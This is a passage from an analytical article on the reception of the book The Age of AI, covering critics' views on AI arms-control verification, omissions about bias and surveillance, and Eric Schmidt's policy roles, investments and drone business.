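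Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher want the great powers to hold a permanent dialogue on military AI. Rivals would compete "within a framework of verifiable limits", a phrase that Gizmodo quotes, and would know in general terms what the other side is doing. But they call AI "ethereal, opaque, and easily distributed" and concede that this makes verification difficult. They add that early limits may stifle the technology or encourage states to hide what they have, while late ones may come after the damage is done. Nye asked how anyone would verify compliance, and whether weapons that learn might evolve to get around the restrictions. The book describes the verification problem well, but its framework depends on solving it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) also discusses the features that make military AI hard to control, but then sets out steps that states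 could take now to improve the chances of later agreements.

The authors have a partial defence. They point out that professors at Harvard, MIT and Caltech worked out the concepts of nuclear arms control before treaties and government agencies followed. By that precedent, a book that calls for similar thinking about AI doesn't need to propose a treaty. The defence is weaker for civilian AI, because governments had already begun to agree on principles for it. Rotenberg noted that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had set out AI principles in 2019 and that the G20 countries had backed similar ones. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, endorsed a recommendation on AI ethics in the month the book appeared.

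### Inevitability

Rotenberg found in the book "a deep current of technological determinism", the view that a technology develops and spreads by its own logic, whatever societies choose. But Roose commended the authors for avoiding "A.I. fatalism", the belief that people are powerless to change AI's course, and quoted their statement that humans can still "shape it with our values".

Rotenberg's criticism fits what the authors say about whether AI will spread, and Roose's praise fits what they say about its use. The Wall Street Journal essay says AI's advance "is inevitable", while the book, as The Economist quotes it, says "may be inevitable". Both versions leave open where that advance will lead. The last chapter calls it "infeasible" for a society to give up AI, though individuals and families in liberal countries may opt out if they accept the drawbacks. It adds that people may have "no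 choice but to foster AI" but have a duty to shape it.

The distinction between whether AI advances and where it leads is less secure than the authors suggest. They expect AI to advance because countries and companies compete, but the same competition limits the choice of where it leads. They warn that competition could force the use of artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn roughly as wide a range of tasks as people can, before anyone has assessed the risks. They also ask whether leaders facing an enemy with AI could responsibly decide not to use their own. If rivals cannot agree on limits, whoever moves first may in practice decide where AI leads. The lack of detail about how to verify such limits is therefore a serious gap in their argument.

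Rotenberg overstated his case in places. He quoted the authors as writing that where an AI is better than a person at a task, "failing to apply that AI … may appear increasingly as perverse or even negligent". The omitted words appear to include "at least as an adjunct", which would make the sentence about using AI alongside people. Even as he quoted it, the authors are predicting how a refusal will look to others. That prediction could still create pressure to use AI. Nye wondered whether doctors who overrule a machine's reading of a mammogram will face malpractice suits. If they do, an optional aid will soon become hard to refuse.

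Rotenberg also wrote that the authors want people to accept an AI's refusal of credit or a job interview "without explanation", and he feared a return to an age of faith. In the last chapter, however, the authors ask those who deploy AI to explain what it is doing, call the temptation to treat its output as "quasi-divine" misguided, and warn that deference would erode human reason. Rotenberg's criticism was stronger on Immanuel Kant, the German Enlightenment philosopher. The authors emphasize Kant's view that human knowledge has limits. Rotenberg replied that Kant also told people to have the courage to use their own understanding, and distrusted guardians who would judge for them.

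### Omissions

AI trained on past decisions can repeat past discrimination in hiring, housing, medicine and criminal sentencing. Rotenberg thought *The Age of AI* brushed this aside. The book says bias "is not limited to AI" and gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which tends to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients. The example is accurate, but it doesn't help someone whom a biased system has turned down. The authors knew of the problem, since their Wall Street Journal essay calls concerns about biased data well-founded.

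Rotenberg also objected to the book's statement that search engines serve the interests of the user. He wrote that search companies earn money from advertising and have reasons to favour their own products and keep people on their sites, whereas anyone can learn a library's classification system. The last chapter acknowledges that AI is "excellent" at delivering addictive content and that social media have not produced enlightened debate, but it says that companies do not run their news feeds to promote polarisation. That may be true of their intentions, but the chapter omits the mechanism Nye described, in which algorithms seek clicks, and so advertising, by showing users ever more extreme views.

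The Economist identified the most serious omission, which is that the book does not discuss the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China. China's rulers have imprisoned many of them in camps that depend partly on surveillance technology. The last chapter does mention "new dimensions of social monitoring and control", in a list that also includes scientific breakthroughs and economic efficiencies. It adds that people without a say in AI may feel watched by something they did not choose. But it does not name any government that monitors people or any group that has suffered from being monitored. The Economist thought the chapter on platforms read as if the authors were "wary of offending any particular business or government".

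### The case for the book

Despite these faults, The Economist called the book a "salutary warning" and "a muscular contribution" to one of the century's most pressing debates. Its reviewer enjoyed the history of reason and thought the discussion of international security was the most substantial part, and that it carried special weight because Kissinger and Schmidt had both advised the US armed forces. Nye found the book "a wonderfully readable introduction". In the US Army War College's journal Parameters, Russell Glenn (2023) called it a "short, effective primer" whose implications for national security deserved attention, but said readers who knew AI well would learn little.

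At Air University, Major Williams most admired the authors' willingness to ask how AI might change centuries-old beliefs, while insisting that it would stay under human control. He was less persuaded by their use of history. They describe AI as unlike any earlier technology, yet explain its effects through ancient religion and philosophy. Williams thought these examples could not show whether AI differs from inventions such as automatic weapons, which also changed how people behaved.

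These reviews support the book as an introduction, especially to the strategic problem, but they are weaker evidence about the technology. The Economist and Nye largely repeated the book's account of how researchers found halicin, and Nye also accepted its claim that GPT-3 meets Turing's standard. Reviewers disagreed partly about the intended reader. Publishers Weekly (2021), reviewing the book more than four months before publication, also called it a primer, but a "stolid and unimaginative" one in which AlphaZero and halicin "come up time and time again". Even Roose allowed that it might be a useful summary for beginners.

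### Later proposals and agreements

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were no more specific when they wrote about ChatGPT for The Wall Street Journal in 2023. They wanted the chatbot to recognise and convey what it does not know, and teachers to train students to question it. They preferred "strong cultural norms, rather than legal enforcement" to contain society's reliance on machines. These proposals are less useful to a regulator than the book's passage on certification.

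Kissinger's next article, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), was much more concrete. Writing in Foreign Affairs with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, he proposed that the president and Congress create a commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence. It would draw up mandatory safeguards, including a requirement that companies test new models for extreme risks before release. They also warned that AI might help small groups produce deadly viruses, a danger such tests could cover. Kissinger and Allison rejected a six-month pause and a global governing body, arguing that no great power has given up a technology that a rival might use against it. But they pointed out that rivals can restrict parts of such a technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and limited missile defences.

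They also asked Presidents Biden and Xi to meet in November 2023, compare their views of the risks and appoint a joint group of scientists. In the longer run they wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check how countries use nuclear material. But they conceded that AI's deployment "is difficult to observe", so the agency would still need something it could inspect. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raised the political objection that Washington was asking for Beijing's help while using export controls to hold back China's AI.

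Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. A year later, in Lima, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement matches one of the book's main demands, but it included no way to verify compliance.

*Genesis*, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, came out in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. In The Spectator (2025), Mitchell Reiss called it a "holistic analysis" and compared the mood it left to that of the months before August 1914. Kirkus Reviews (2024) summed it up as "unsettling thoughts on AI from some big-league thinkers". *Genesis* extends the philosophical side of *The Age of AI* but adds little detail to its proposals. It discusses whether people will become more like AIs or AIs more like people,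 and whether an AI could have dignity, which the authors doubt because AIs are not born and do not die.

Schmidt was more definite in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. It proposed that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. He was vaguer at a Harvard discussion with Allison that December. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), he expected AI to be improving itself within four years and said that somebody would have to declare when it had gone too far, but "it is not agreed to where that point is". His clearest proposal there was that the US government and non-profit organisations should spend more on openly available models, so that Chinese ones did not spread unopposed.

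Governments have made little progress on rules for autonomous weapons, the kind of weapon that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher most feared. Before a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating such rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Activists accused Russia and the United States of weakening the text, and Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate". The delegates did not decide what the accord would contain or whether it would be binding, so nobody can yet say how a country would show that it had complied.

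## Eric Schmidt's business and defence interests

The Economist suspected that the authors were trying not to offend any business or government. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of New York University's AI Now Institute, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, went further in The American Prospect (2021). They called the book's intellectual contribution "marginal" and thought its authors' political aims deserved more attention. They saw the book as part of a campaign to win public money for large technology companies and protect them from regulation. Schmidt had the most obvious stake in such a campaign, and much about his interests is on the public record.

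### Whittaker and Suchman's argument

Whittaker and Suchman begin their argument with who owns AI. They write that the methods behind the boom that started around 2010 were decades old, but the supply of computing power and data from the web had grown. A few companies, such as Amazon, Facebook and Google, controlled most of both. Whittaker and Suchman think *The Age of AI* hides this control by describing AI as "already ubiquitous" and as something nobody can "uninvent", as if it had no owners.

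They then ask why the authors insist so often that AI is inevitable. By 2021 campaigners were demanding bans on facial recognition and worker-monitoring software, and had won some. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, seemed more willing to act against the largest firms. If the public can refuse AI, companies whose growth depends on it have a reason to persuade people that it is inevitable.

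Whittaker and Suchman also connect the book to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Schmidt chaired. In March 2021 the commission recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI and warned that China might overtake the United States. Whittaker and Suchman find the same case in the commission's report and in the book. In their reading, both treat the big companies' computing power as national infrastructure and propose remedies that would enrich those companies. The remedies would also pay for AI research at leading universities, which would discourage academics from criticising the industry. Whittaker and Suchman argue that readers are meant to conclude that the companies matter too much to the country for the government to regulate them or break them up. They add that the book praises the platforms for a service "on a scale that represents a civilizational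 event" and portrays government as poorly equipped to oversee them.

Whittaker and Suchman also criticise the book for "product placement". They list eight examples in it that came from Google, its parent company or a firm it had bought. Four are DeepMind's: AlphaZero, its successor MuZero, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and a system that cut energy use in data centres. The others are the language model BERT, Google Search, Google Translate and Google Assistant. Competitors appear too, but the book's example from Microsoft is the racist chatbot Tay, and its example from Facebook is faulty content moderation.

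Whittaker and Suchman also object to the book's omissions. It says almost nothing about labour and does not mention the climate impact of large AI systems. It uses the Dutch East India Company to illustrate a beneficial network effect without mentioning the company's colonial violence or its part in the slave trade. Whittaker and Suchman argue that a fuller account of AI's harms would make a technological race with China look much less attractive.

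Whittaker and Suchman's last piece of evidence is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt launched four weeks before the book came out. They call it a "shadow lobbying organization". Schmidt has said he modelled it on the Special Studies Project of the 1950s, which Kissinger led and Nelson Rockefeller paid for. That project argued for a vast increase in US military spending to meet the Soviet threat, and Whittaker and Suchman expected Schmidt to do the same with China as the enemy.

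### The record up to publication

In 2016, while he was still executive chairman of Alphabet, Schmidt became chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. Two years later Mac Thornberry, then chair of the House Armed Services Committee, appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The other commissioners included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Schmidt left Alphabet's board in 2019 but remained a large shareholder, so he still had a financial interest in Google's success.

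The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued the NSCAI after the commission failed to act on EPIC's requests for records, and a court ordered the commission to open its meetings and files. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, Winters (2022) reported that Schmidt had filed a 38-page disclosure of his financial conflicts of interest, far longer than his fellow commissioners' filings. The length suggests that he had many interests to declare, but the government withheld every page, so readers cannot see what they were.

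Winters listed some of Schmidt's business interests that were known by April 2022. Schmidt was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military, and also invested in the software company Abacus.AI. He held a fifth of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw and was a founding investor in SandboxAQ, a spin-off from Alphabet. The list gives no dates for these stakes, and SandboxAQ became a separate company only in 2022, so the list doesn't show what Schmidt owned while he was writing the book.

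Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the commission's proposals to Congress in *Joint Written Testimony*. They said the government should double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026. They also wanted a national research infrastructure with cloud computing and open data, and proposed to strengthen American companies by "creating markets for AI". Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google all sell cloud computing, so Whittaker and Suchman were right that the proposals could bring these companies business, although the stated purpose of the infrastructure was to widen access for researchers.

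Congress adopted much of this. The commission drafted legislation as well as recommendations, and some of its wording became federal law unchanged. At an event in September 2021, Schmidt credited his staff with the idea of writing "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass". In 2010 he had taken a different view, telling a conference audience that it was shocking how many laws lobbyists wrote. When his interviewer suggested that Google was itself one of the great incumbent companies, Schmidt replied, "But we don't write the laws."

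The NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021, and Schmidt announced the SCSP on 5 October. The commission's executive director became the SCSP's chief executive, and more than a dozen commission staff moved with him. Thornberry, by then out of Congress, joined its board of advisers. The SCSP's only funder is a charity that Schmidt and his wife control. Schmidt still chaired the SCSP in June 2025, when *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025) covered its exhibition in Washington. The documents thus support Whittaker and Suchman's description of the SCSP as a private continuation of the commission. Whether its work amounts to lobbying is a matter of interpretation. Legally, the SCSP is a charity that publishes reports and recommendations.

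### Later disclosures and Schmidt's replies

The most detailed account of Schmidt's investments is CNBC's October 2022 article *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write AI laws in Washington*. Five months after his appointment to the commission, he invested in the first funding round of Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. By the end of his term, he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies. Schmidt made only a handful of these directly. Venture capital firms that he and his family foundation had helped finance made dozens of the others, so the total includes companies he may not have chosen himself.

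Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that this was "absolutely a conflict of interest", though "technically legal". He thought Schmidt should have told the public about the investments or made none while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken the law or any ethics rule. A spokesperson said, "Eric has given full compliance on everything", and people close to him said he had disclosed the investments to the government in a confidential filing. His biography on the commission's website did not mention the investments. The disagreement was mainly over whether private disclosure was enough for someone with so much influence over public spending.

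In May 2023 Schmidt testified for the SCSP before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and had to declare his interests. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, he wrote that he had "numerous investments" and was a director, officer or adviser of companies including SandboxAQ, Rebellion Defense and the data firm Civis Analytics. He declared no federal grants or contracts on the subject of the hearing for himself or the SCSP. He had to list positions of responsibility but not shareholdings, so the fact that he didn't list Alphabet doesn't mean he had sold his shares.

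A year later the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, examined his links with China. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* cites tax filings showing that the charity behind the SCSP put nearly $17 million into a fund in 2019. The fund passes money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with large holdings in AI. Hillhouse had backed a company whose facial recognition software Chinese police use, and the NSCAI's final report later cited the firm as an example of what the West was competing against.

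The group also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A staff member agreed to help. The Tech Transparency Project argues that this may have broken the rule against using government employees' time for private purposes, but the emails do not show what the staff recommended, and the group reports no official finding against Schmidt. The SCSP declined to comment, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

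These findings show that Schmidt's charity invested in an industry he was warning Congress about. They make it less likely that he exaggerated the Chinese threat for profit, since US restrictions on Chinese AI could have reduced the fund's value. On the same trip he told Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister, that the United States should treat China as a competitor and not an enemy, according to a summary by her research centre at Tsinghua University. *The Age of AI* recommends much the same combination of rivalry and dialogue.

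Schmidt's influence also has critics on the American right. Fox News covered a report by the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, on how his investments and political relationships had given him power over AI policy.

### Perennial Autonomy

Schmidt's largest known defence business came after the book. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine*, he started a drone company called White Stork in 2023, after meeting Ukrainian officials the year before. It has since operated as Project Eagle and Swift Beat, and is now Perennial Autonomy. He cannot have written *The Age of AI* to promote this company, because the book predates both the company and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

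The company's best-known product is Merops, a cheap drone that intercepts other drones. In July 2025 Schmidt, as chief executive, signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister to supply interceptors, reconnaissance drones and strike drones. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025) says the company was to supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year, at cost price. DefenseScoop reported in May 2026 that, by the company's own count, Merops had brought down more than 4,000 Russian drones since mid-2024.

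The Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave Perennial a three-year contract that month. The $500 million reported in headlines is the most the government may order under it. In July, Janes (2026) reported that the task force had not yet placed any orders under the contract, though the company also had a separate $5.2 million contract for testing. In September the company came first in the long-range strike category of a Pentagon competition for small attack drones. The competition involved 1,858 flights by drones from 19 companies, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. The department ordered 8,000 of Perennial's drones as a result, according to Terrill (2026) in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*. By October the US Army had also made Merops a programme of record, which gives it a regular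 place in the Army's budget. Newdick (2026) reported in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* that this took 142 days.

The book's distinction between AI-enabled and autonomous weapons is hard to apply to Perennial's products. The War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Awards $500 Million Counter-UAS Contract* describes them as using AI to find and track targets while soldiers keep authority over lethal force, which makes them AI-enabled. Yet the company advertised its success in the September competition as "precise, autonomous engagement". Schmidt now sells weapons close to the book's dividing line, and an outsider can't easily tell from these descriptions how much the person in charge still decides.

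### Whether the interests shaped the book

An author's financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. For example, AlphaZero beat Stockfish regardless of who owned shares in Alphabet. If Schmidt's interests had shaped the book, there should be some evidence of it in the book's choice of examples and its advice.

The examples only modestly support the charge. Of the three systems on which the argument rests, only AlphaZero came from Google. *The Age of AI* also overrates GPT-3, which came from OpenAI, whose main corporate backer was Google's competitor Microsoft. It exaggerates the story of halicin too, but that work came from MIT, so Huttenlocher's position there is the more relevant interest. Google is prominent among the remaining examples partly because DeepMind had produced several of the period's most famous results. Kissinger had already used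 the example of Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, in his 2018 essay, so Schmidt did not introduce it to embarrass Microsoft.

Whittaker and Suchman also look at Schmidt's co-authors. They point out that Huttenlocher's college at MIT opened with the help of $350 million from Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder of the investment group Blackstone, and that Huttenlocher chaired the board of the MacArthur Foundation, which funds groups that try to hold technology companies to account. They do not mention his seat on Amazon's board, which is a more direct interest in how the book treats network platforms.

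The critics' case on regulation is stronger against Schmidt than against the book. *The Age of AI* calls for professional certification, monitoring and audits of important AI systems, though in little detail. In an interview in December 2021, the month after publication, Schmidt asked, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens", and argued that early rules would slow American companies down while China pressed ahead. Marc Rotenberg noted in Issues in Science and Technology that Schmidt had also criticised the European Union's planned AI law, mainly for its attempt to make AI transparent. The book is milder, perhaps because it had two other authors. But it is also more optimistic than the essay Kissinger wrote alone in 2018, as one would expect if Schmidt influenced it. His sincere opinions would have had the same effect as his investments, and readers cannot tell the two apart from the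 text.

The book's call for arms restraint does not fit the charge well. The military reviewer Glenn listed the need for international agreements among its primary themes. While promoting the book, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021) also wrote *Machines Don't Blink* for Newsweek, on the dangers of military brinkmanship. People who only wanted to sell weapons would hardly have given such prominence to limits on them. Still, the limits the three had in mind would cost a defence contractor little. The NSCAI had already told Congress that a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons was "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States". In the same testimony it asked for a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and for talks with rivals about how AI might affect a crisis. The book's proposals are close to the commission's, and both leave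 plenty of room for a market in military AI.

*Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt take on AI* treated the same military connections as a reason to trust the authors. Both reactions are reasonable, because advising the armed forces gives a person knowledge as well as loyalties and contacts. How much either should count depends on the claim. Anyone can check the authors' account of halicin against the original paper, so it hardly matters who they are. Their view that no country can risk stopping AI development is a forecast, which readers have to take partly on trust. Whittaker and Suchman's suspicion is most useful there, because Schmidt had a financial interest in people accepting that forecast.

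The critics have commitments of their own. Whittaker had worked at Google, where she helped organise a staff walkout in 2018. In November 2021 she became an adviser on AI to the chair of the FTC, whose firmer approach the review welcomes. EPIC campaigns for binding limits on AI, and Rotenberg was its president when it sued Schmidt's commission. Their claims therefore need checking too, and much of what they say holds up. Schmidt's signed declaration confirms his ties to Rebellion Defense and SandboxAQ, both on EPIC's list, and CNBC independently traced the move of staff from the NSCAI to the SCSP. Some of the inferences are much weaker. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that Chinese AI companies "may be" indirectly funding the SCSP, but its only evidence is that the charity that funds the SCSP holds a stake in a fund that invests in such companies.
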